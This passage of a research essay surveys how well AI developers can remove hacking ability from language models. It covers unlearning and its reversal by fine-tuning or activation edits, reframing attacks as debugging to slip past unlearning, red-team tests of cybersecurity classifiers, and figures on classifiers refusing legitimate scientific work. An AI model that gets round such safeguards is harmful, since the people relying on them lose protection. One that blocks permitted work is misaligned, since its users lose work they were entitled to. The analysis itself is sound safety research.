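| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 49.7 |

RMU did the least harm to general ability but was the easiest to undo. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it lowered the general exam score by six points. Training on 1,000 harmless examples fully restored the removed knowledge in all three models. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's full score without changing its parameters, by cancelling the disturbance in its activations as it ran. They conclude that these unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

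Knowledge that seems removed can sometimes be recovered by changing the form of the question. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used RMU to make models forget geography. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion first only 47% to 60% of the time. But when asked for a yes or no on each candidate answer, they favoured the right one for every fact tested. These edits also did more damage elsewhere than the researchers were willing to accept.

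Harmless text could still contain clues to the hazardous answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) addressed this problem by using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. A model that had truly lost the remaining facts should have done no better than guessing, since the retraining gave no clues to them.

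It wasn't. Deeb and Roger measured success by the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of retraining. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. The ratio isn't adjusted for guessing, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the knowledge was recovered. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 38%, which is still far below 88%.

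Applying RMU more strongly damaged the model further but didn't remove much more information. When Deeb and Roger made it so strong that accuracy on the material to be retained fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. A developer who used this method to remove a dangerous ability could therefore make the model much worse and still leave the information in it.

Unlearning worked better on birthdays that Deeb and Roger had invented and just taught to the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Recently added facts may be easier to erase, so tests that use invented facts probably make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

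Retraining a model on some problems and testing it on the rest can't show whether a skill was removed. Practising some programming problems makes a model better at others, so a higher score on the remaining problems could mean either that the model had kept the skill or that it had relearned it. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability their method doesn't cover.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

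Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model can behave as if it lacks a capability that has not been fully removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" model on English alone. To remove the Korean, they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle did.

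A third model started from random parameters and learned to imitate the same outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Since all three models had behaved alike before that, the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what remained in their parameters.

A plausible explanation is that training changes a model only as much as necessary. The quickest way to stop a bilingual model from producing Korean is to block the ability near the end of the computation. Most of the computation that produces Korean stays intact, and a little fine-tuning can remove the block. A new model starts without this ability and doesn't need to learn it to imitate a teacher that never shows it.

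No developer has an oracle (a model that never learned the material) for a real dangerous subject, so Lee and colleagues approximated one by using ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability in the original model. They then distilled that model into a fresh one. Distillation made all three unlearning methods they tried more durable. The approach also worked for a simple skill, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

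However, the teacher's faults carry over to the student model. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher got 62% of the retained problems and 6.8% of the forbidden ones right. A teacher trained to spread its guesses evenly across answers to forbidden problems did better, with 80% and 1.3%, and its student was harder to retrain.

Distilling into an entirely fresh model means training from scratch again. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

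$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the parameters $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ shrink and random noise $N$, scaled by $\beta$, replaces them. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in RMU.) Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage destroys more of the hidden ability but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% as much compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

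The method saves 20% to 40% of the cost of pretraining a frontier model, but the remaining cost is still very large. It is more attractive to a company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because the company can first make the large model unlearn the dangerous subject at little extra cost.

A model loses general ability if the repair is too short. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the knowledge became harder to restore, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. The researchers attribute the loss to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

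This method has a more basic limit when an ability comes from general skill. At best, it turns an unlearned model into something like a model trained on filtered data. If such a model could become good at hacking by practising programming, the distilled model could too.

### Removing a programming language

The most informative experiment on removing a skill is also by Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection. They tried to make Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, forget the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. They tested the model by running the programs it wrote, which measures skill much better than multiple-choice questions do. They rejected any edit that lowered the success rate in Python or Bash by more than ten percentage points.

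With RMU applied to all 36 layers, the model's Perl got worse slowly and then collapsed. The share of problems it solved fell from 93.9% to 45.5% over 367 training steps, then to 11.4% in the next six. This leaves a developer very little room to stop after the skill has gone but before other skills suffer. Another method, which pushes activations towards random noise, made Perl collapse even more abruptly, and further training with it lowered the success rate in Bash by 20 to 25 percentage points.

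Five further runs used an automatic rule to stop RMU at the right moment. In three of them, damage to Bash exceeded its limit before performance in Perl had fallen far enough. Damage to Bash still exceeded the limit first in all five runs that included Bash in the retain set. Perl borrowed much of its syntax from Unix shells such as Bash, which may be why the two were so hard to separate. Writing exploits probably has even more in common with debugging, so those two skills may be harder still to separate.

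Changing a single layer gave much better control, and all five runs met the limits on damage. But the target was only to cut Perl performance by a little more than half, to a success rate of about 41%. If attempts were independent, a user would get a working program within three tries about 79% of the time. Eight examples were also enough to restore at least half of the lost performance. The single-layer edit therefore failed to remove the skill, and more forceful methods usually damaged related skills or left the model producing cut-off or empty answers.

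Facts were somewhat easier to remove cleanly than Perl. When Proud and Fram made the model forget who had directed certain films, every choice of layers produced at least two clean results in five runs. When they removed Perl, editing several layers produced between zero and two clean results. They used different settings and targets for the two tasks, so this is only weak evidence that skills are harder to remove than facts.

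Some edits also became weaker when the researchers saved the model. Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with 16-bit ones, and rounding cancels any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a parameter's value. In early runs, the versions in training suppressed correct Perl 2.3 to 7.2 times as much as the saved models did, so testing only the training versions would have greatly overstated the removal.

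*Reveal and Release* (2025) reports a more successful attempt to remove coding altogether. The forget set was a model's own solutions to programming exercises, and the retain set was school mathematics problems. Afterwards the model solved none of the problems on a strict coding test, and the paper reports that unrelated skills survived. But removing all programming while keeping school mathematics is easier than removing Perl while keeping Bash. A score of zero can also mean that the model no longer produces code in a usable form, as happened in some of the Perl runs.

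Another approach is to find where a skill resides and change only that part. Proud and Fram tried four such methods, and none clearly beat untargeted edits. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports better results with LOCUS, a method that looks for the parts of a model that cause a capability, estimates which patterns of activity support it, and then alters those patterns in directions that should interfere little with other abilities. LOCUS kept considerably more general ability than methods that alter the whole model, and the advantage grew as the forgetting became stronger. Fine-tuning took longer to restore the capability but could still bring part of it back. Better targeting may reduce collateral damage without making the removal permanent.

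### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning may leave a fact it was meant to forget out of its answer but mention it in its reasoning, or work it out from things it still knows. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for such models as removing the influence of the forgotten data from both the reasoning and the answer.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) extends RMU to meet this requirement. The researchers prompt the model to reason about text from the forget set, then scramble its activations on the reasoning it produces. Another term in the objective trains the model on worked examples of ordinary reasoning to preserve its general reasoning ability.

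Both papers aim to preserve reasoning. That makes sense when the danger lies in a particular fact, but if a model can find software flaws because it reasons well about code, these methods preserve the source of that ability. Researchers found a related difficulty when they made models forget well-known algorithms. The models recovered most of the easier ones when given problems that required them. To prevent that, a developer would have to stop the model from reasoning about a whole class of problems, including harmless ones.

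### The forget set for an ability with no data of its own

All these methods need examples of what the model should lose. A developer can collect the papers that report a pathogen's properties, but it is much less clear what to collect for an ability that emerged from general training.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term "machine unlearning" should keep its original, stricter meaning. If a developer trained a model on data $D$ and wants to unlearn a subset $F$, the result should be practically indistinguishable from a model trained on $D$ without $F$. By this definition, WMDP doesn't measure unlearning, because it checks whether scores fall and doesn't compare the model with one trained without $F$.

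The distinction matters most for what Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities, abilities that a model gained from certain data but that extend beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trained a model on another developer's mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. The model could refuse every question in that collection and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the solutions. Proper unlearning would also have to remove that improvement, unless a model trained without those solutions would have been just as good.

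Under the strict definition, unlearning should leave a model as if it had never trained on the removed data. This makes emergent abilities hard to remove, because a model that would have learned to hack without any security data should still be able to hack after perfectly unlearning that data. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a rough idea of the result. Perfectly unlearning the late-stage security material from Moonshot's unfiltered version should produce a model like the released one, which still solved most of the exploit tasks. The unlearning would fully meet the strict definition but do very little for safety.

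The developer could enlarge $F$ to include everything that contributed to the ability, but for hacking that would include much of what taught the model to program. Under the strict definition, the developer would therefore remove either too little or far too much.

When an ability can't be traced to particular documents, the best option is to define the forget set by behaviour. Lee and colleagues define theirs as a collection of examples that demonstrate the unwanted ability, whether or not the model ever trained on them. In *Reveal and Release*, the model produces the examples itself. A developer could record a model's successful attacks in a test environment and use them as the forget set, with records of ordinary debugging as the retain set. The developer wouldn't need to explain how the ability arose, and could measure the result by how often the model's attacks still succeed.

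Yoon and colleagues accept that removing unwanted behaviour is a worthwhile goal, but point out that somebody has to decide where that behaviour begins. Refusing to help with a bomb could mean withholding only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry too. In computer security, a short program that triggers a flaw might be the first stage of an attack or part of a bug report.

A behavioural forget set also contains a lot of behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Much of a successful attack uses the same steps as ordinary debugging, so training against the whole record would tend to weaken debugging too. If the retain set protects debugging, the model may most easily satisfy both objectives by recognising tasks that look like attacks and failing only on those. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU behaves somewhat like this, because certain keywords trigger its scrambling.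 A user might get the ability back from such a model by presenting the attack as ordinary debugging.

Unlearning is more likely to work if attacks include a few essential steps that ordinary work seldom needs, such as getting past a browser's defences. The developer could then train against only those steps, which would leave the model able to find flaws but worse at exploiting them. This applies the bottleneck argument to unlearning. None of these experiments tested it on a model that can carry out a complete attack. Anthropic may have attempted something similar with Opus 4.7.

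Such a removal would also have to survive the developer's own later training. A few harmless examples restored most of Zephyr's hazardous biology knowledge, so another round of reinforcement learning on programming could plausibly restore a suppressed hacking ability, even if it included no security tasks. A developer who relies on unlearning would need to apply it after all other training and retest the model after every update.

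## What suppression costs in general and neighbouring abilities

Suppressing a model's hacking ability can have three kinds of drawbacks. The model may reason worse about everything. It may reason as well as before but get worse at legitimate work that resembles hacking, such as debugging or checking a company's own software for flaws. Or the model may be unchanged, but a safety classifier may wrongly block some users. Only the first would mean that a safer model has to be less intelligent overall.

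### Dangerous and general scores rise together

The evidence that dangerous and general abilities go together comes mostly from comparing many models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models (models fresh from pretraining) on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that explains the most variation between models, then the one that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together explained about 97%.

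Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only weaker models and their scores on simple tests. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. Hacking is largely programming over many steps, so programming ability would probably contribute most to predicting hacking ability too.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to dangerous knowledge and found that it closely follows general capability. The paper compared a general capability score, calculated from 12 ordinary tests, with scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Across chat models, the rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints these figures with a minus sign because it scores WMDP so that a higher number means a safer model.) GPQA, an ordinary test of graduate-level science,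 had a lower correlation with the same capability score, at 0.777. What models were willing to do was much less closely related to general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 with the capability score.

Newer analyses also find a general factor, though it is not always as dominant. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a more varied set of tests and finds that the first component explains about half the variation in scores. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

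*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. The first component explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. However, the later group contains only four models, and with so few, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

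### What the correlation leaves open

Language models' scores on dangerous and general abilities would rise together even if the abilities were unrelated, because newer models usually have more training compute, more parameters and more data on every subject, including the dangerous ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, children with larger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. A correlation between two abilities therefore doesn't show that suppressing one would harm the other.

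Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer can only raise or lower that ability and could not leave out hacking alone. In the "contingent" world, customers want all the abilities and developers work on them all at once, but the abilities are separate, so a developer could leave out hacking.

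The second component in Epoch AI's data slightly supports the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the second component is borderline significant.

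A simple model shows what the correlation measures. Suppose that a model's score on a dangerous task is

$$h = \lambda g + s,$$

where $g$ is its general ability, $\lambda$ is how much the task depends on general ability, and $s$ is knowledge or skill specific to the task. If $g$ and $s$ vary independently, the squared correlation between the dangerous score and general ability is

$$r^2 = \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

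The correlation of 0.860 for cybersecurity gives an $r^2$ of about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the variation would come from specific knowledge. But $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ measures how much existing models differ in that knowledge, not how much they have. If every developer trains on the same security writing, every model has a similarly high $s$ and the correlation is close to 1. A developer who filtered out that writing could still lower $h$ considerably without changing $g$. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology, and Kimi K3 was a strong general model that could not finish a browser exploit.

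A developer can't remove the $\lambda g$ part without weakening the model. If $\lambda g$ alone is enough for a dangerous attack, removing all of $s$ won't prevent one. Correlations between models can't show how large each part is, so researchers have to change a model's training and measure what it loses.

### Leaving code out of training

The most drastic way to keep a model from learning to hack would be to leave programming out of its training data altogether. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) did this with some models in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, but their aim was to find out whether code helps with tasks unrelated to it. They pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of code and ordinary text. For the text-only models, they removed everything from GitHub and StackExchange.

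In one study, the best training recipe that included code improved reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2% and world knowledge by 4.2% compared with training on text alone. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54. Programming performance rose twelvefold. By these figures, leaving out all code would lower a model's reasoning score by about 8% and its programming score by over 90%.

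Too much code also hurt performance. In a comparison of six mixtures, the one with about a quarter code performed best overall. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares existing models instead of training new ones for each mixture, puts the best share of code for language tasks at 15% to 25%.

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute that code itself helps reasoning. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated "pure" code (programs without comments or explanations) from documents that mix code with prose. They trained one set of models on everything and another without the pure code, replacing it with more of the other material to keep the total the same. Including pure code made the models much better at programming but lowered their performance on mathematics tests by 14.38% overall, with the greatest loss on hard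 problems. They think earlier studies credited code with gains that came from the mixed documents.

The two experiments are compatible if models learn to reason mainly from explanations that accompany code. Aryabumi and colleagues removed StackExchange, which is full of such explanations, while Zhao and colleagues kept mixed documents in both versions. This suggests that developers who filter out security material can delete bare exploit programs with little harm to general reasoning. Articles that explain step by step how a flaw works may contribute more to reasoning, but there are presumably too few of them in the data for their removal to matter much.

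When researchers remove code and keep the total amount of text fixed, they also measure the benefit of whatever replaces it. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore also tests mixtures that add code without reducing ordinary language. A frontier developer with more text than it can use would lose less by filtering than one short of good data.

These experiments measure what pretraining on code contributes, but not what a model gains from practising programming in reinforcement learning, which matters much more for today's reasoning models. Leaving programming out of reinforcement learning as well could weaken general reasoning considerably more.

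### Reasoning lost to safety training

Safety training can damage general reasoning even when it isn't meant to remove any knowledge. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples and five passes over the data. One set of examples, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. In the other, DirectRefusal, every example had the same kind of brief reasoning followed by a refusal. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science:

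| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the reasoning score by almost half, to below its level before the reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss the "safety tax" and write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

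The experiment changed the model's willingness to answer, so it doesn't show what else a model would lose if a capability were removed. The loss may also come from the training method, since a model that sees the same brief reasoning in 1,000 examples could easily learn to think briefly about everything. Huan and colleagues similarly found that imitation damaged skills that reinforcement learning preserved.

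Another result from Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. A different model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point on the science test after SafeChain training, while s1.1-32B lost seven. The SafeChain examples also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, so they probably resembled the way this model already reasoned. But the training also did less to reduce this model's share of harmful answers, which fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

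More recent work tries to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so short reasoning alone may not explain the damage that Huang and colleagues found. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses imitation only as a warm-up, followed by reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. The paper counts any fall in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training as a tax.

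Direct attempts to remove dangerous capabilities have mostly reduced general ability only slightly, except when researchers filtered data very aggressively or applied unlearning very strongly. Losses have been larger in subjects close to the target.

### Attack and defence use the same skill

It is hard to suppress a model's ability to attack software without also weakening its ability to defend it, because defenders need much the same skill as attackers. To repair its software, a company first has to find the flaws, by the same guessing and checking an attacker uses. The work differs only after a flaw is found, when the defender writes a repair and the attacker writes an exploit.

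Defenders sometimes need exploits too. A company may hire penetration testers to attack its systems and expose weaknesses. A working exploit can also show that a flaw is serious enough to repair immediately. If a developer removed a model's ability to find or exploit flaws, both defenders and criminals would lose its help.

Anthropic instead restricts what people can use the ability for. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary file of machine instructions. Software companies often give customers only the binary. Anthropic says it lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code for any user, but its classifiers block the same search in binaries. The reasoning is that people who maintain software have its source code, while attackers often don't. The classifiers also block penetration testing and exploit writing.

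This rule gives attackers some help and denies defenders some. Anyone can download the source code of Firefox or FFmpeg, so an attacker can use Opus 5 to look for flaws in it, but would have to write the exploit without the model's help. Malware analysts usually have only the binary, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, warns that the classifiers may interrupt their work. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries.

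The same distinction would be difficult to make by changing the model itself. Understanding a binary takes some specialised knowledge, but recognising a memory error in it takes much of the same understanding as recognising one in source code. A classifier can treat requests about binaries and source code differently because it classifies the requests without changing the model's skills.

### How often classifiers block legitimate work

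Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations. When the probe flags something, a separate language model decides whether to block the conversation.

The second stage is valuable because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a detector flags 99% of them and 1% of the rest. It would flag 990 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about ten out of eleven flags would be mistakes. If a second stage cleared nine-tenths of the flagged legitimate requests and none of the malicious ones, about half of the remaining flags would still be mistakes.

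Frontier-Bench gives some idea of how often safety classifiers interrupt legitimate work. It has 74 difficult tasks, many of them in science and engineering, such as simulating physics or analysing biological data. In Anthropic's own runs, Fable 5's classifiers refused 42% of calls to the model, affecting 26% of attempts. Opus 5's classifiers refused 5% of calls, affecting 4% of attempts. The older Opus 4.8 answered the refused calls instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered its safety classifiers on this test. Most of the tasks are presumably legitimate, although some of the flagged ones may have involved security or sensitive biology.

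The refusals also distort the scores. Opus 5 scored 44.4%, Fable 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 18.7%, but Fable 5's result combines its own work with that of Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 succeeded at a rate $x$ in the 74% of attempts without refusals, and the other 26% succeeded at Opus 4.8's average rate, then

$$0.74x + 0.26 \times 0.187 = 0.337,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.39$. If all the attempts with refusals failed, $x$ would be about 0.46. Provided that the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others, Fable 5 without its classifiers would therefore have scored between 39% and 46%. The underlying model may be about as good as Opus 5 at these tasks, so Opus 5's lead on this test is poor evidence that it is the better programmer.

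Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* quotes the company as saying they are "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, which is close to the difference on Frontier-Bench. Anthropic found that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly the same share of harmful requests, so much of Fable 5's blocking was apparently avoidable. But part of the reduction comes from the decision to allow searches of source code, so Anthropic also changed what it counts as harmful.

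The model's own refusals appear to be a much smaller problem. Opus 5 wrongly refused 0.09% of sensitive but acceptable requests in Anthropic's tests through the API with no system prompt. Those tests cover many subjects besides hacking and leave out the production classifiers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 5%.

A classifier also has to withstand people who try to get around it. Anthropic had an automated attacker make up to 400 calls to Opus 5 per task and let it go back and try another approach whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker rarely succeeded. In about 100 hours of testing, the outside company Trajectory Labs completed one of the example attacks, by a method that Anthropic does not expect to work easily on others. Two other companies completed none. These results are encouraging, but anyone who finds a general way past the classifiers can use the model's full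 ability.

### Verified access and weaker models

Developers can reduce how much suppression hinders legitimate users by checking who they are. The October version of Anthropic's programme has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and covers models including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Applicants describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Everyone else can still use the public models to review code, repair known flaws and look for flaws in their own source code.

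Verification leaves out some people with good reasons to apply. Independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws can get only Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. Anthropic reviews every organisation that applies for the highest level with the US government. It considers the legal environment an applicant operates in and whether someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A competent defender might therefore get less help than an average one because of the country it operates in.

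Approved users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse. They need separate approval to use their access on a customer's code or systems, and Anthropic can restrict or withdraw their access if they misuse it. In return, they can use abilities that a developer would otherwise have to remove for everyone.

Falling back to a weaker model softens the effect of a mistaken block. In Anthropic's own applications, a request that Opus 5's classifiers flag goes to Opus 4.8 by default, so a scientist whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The fallback doesn't automatically give an attacker everything the weaker model can do, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 can reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known flaws without those safeguards and 1% with them.

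A fallback to a weaker model worsens answers more when the gap in ability between the two models is larger, so a developer can reduce the loss by improving the weaker one. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic began sending it the biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, which had previously gone to Opus 4.8. The affected users got a considerably better model without any change to Fable 5.

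A developer can also release only the weaker model. This needs no classifier to recognise attacks, but it denies everyone the stronger model's general ability. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.8 as its best public model to avoid releasing one that was better at hacking, users would have missed all the other improvements in later models. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 69.2% to 79.2%. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models deal with unfamiliar problems, it rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. Of all these options, withholding the stronger model most clearly reduces the general ability available to users, even though the model itself is undamaged.

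### Why blocking can't protect open weights

A classifier leaves general ability intact because it is separate from the model, but that separation also means it can't protect a model that people download. Even if the developer published the classifier along with the weights, users could run the model without it. Verification has the same weakness, since the developer can't refuse service to someone who has their own copy of the model.

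Training a model to refuse puts the safeguard into the weights, but a small amount of fine-tuning can usually remove that safeguard. An open-weight developer that wants lasting protection therefore has to reduce the dangerous capability or release a weaker model. Moonshot reduced the capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving out security material, which limited the model's skill for both defenders and attackers.

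Closed models depend on the secrecy of their weights in the same way. Anthropic's listed safeguards for chemical and biological risks include classifiers, access controls and protection against the theft of model weights. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, because the two products share an underlying model.
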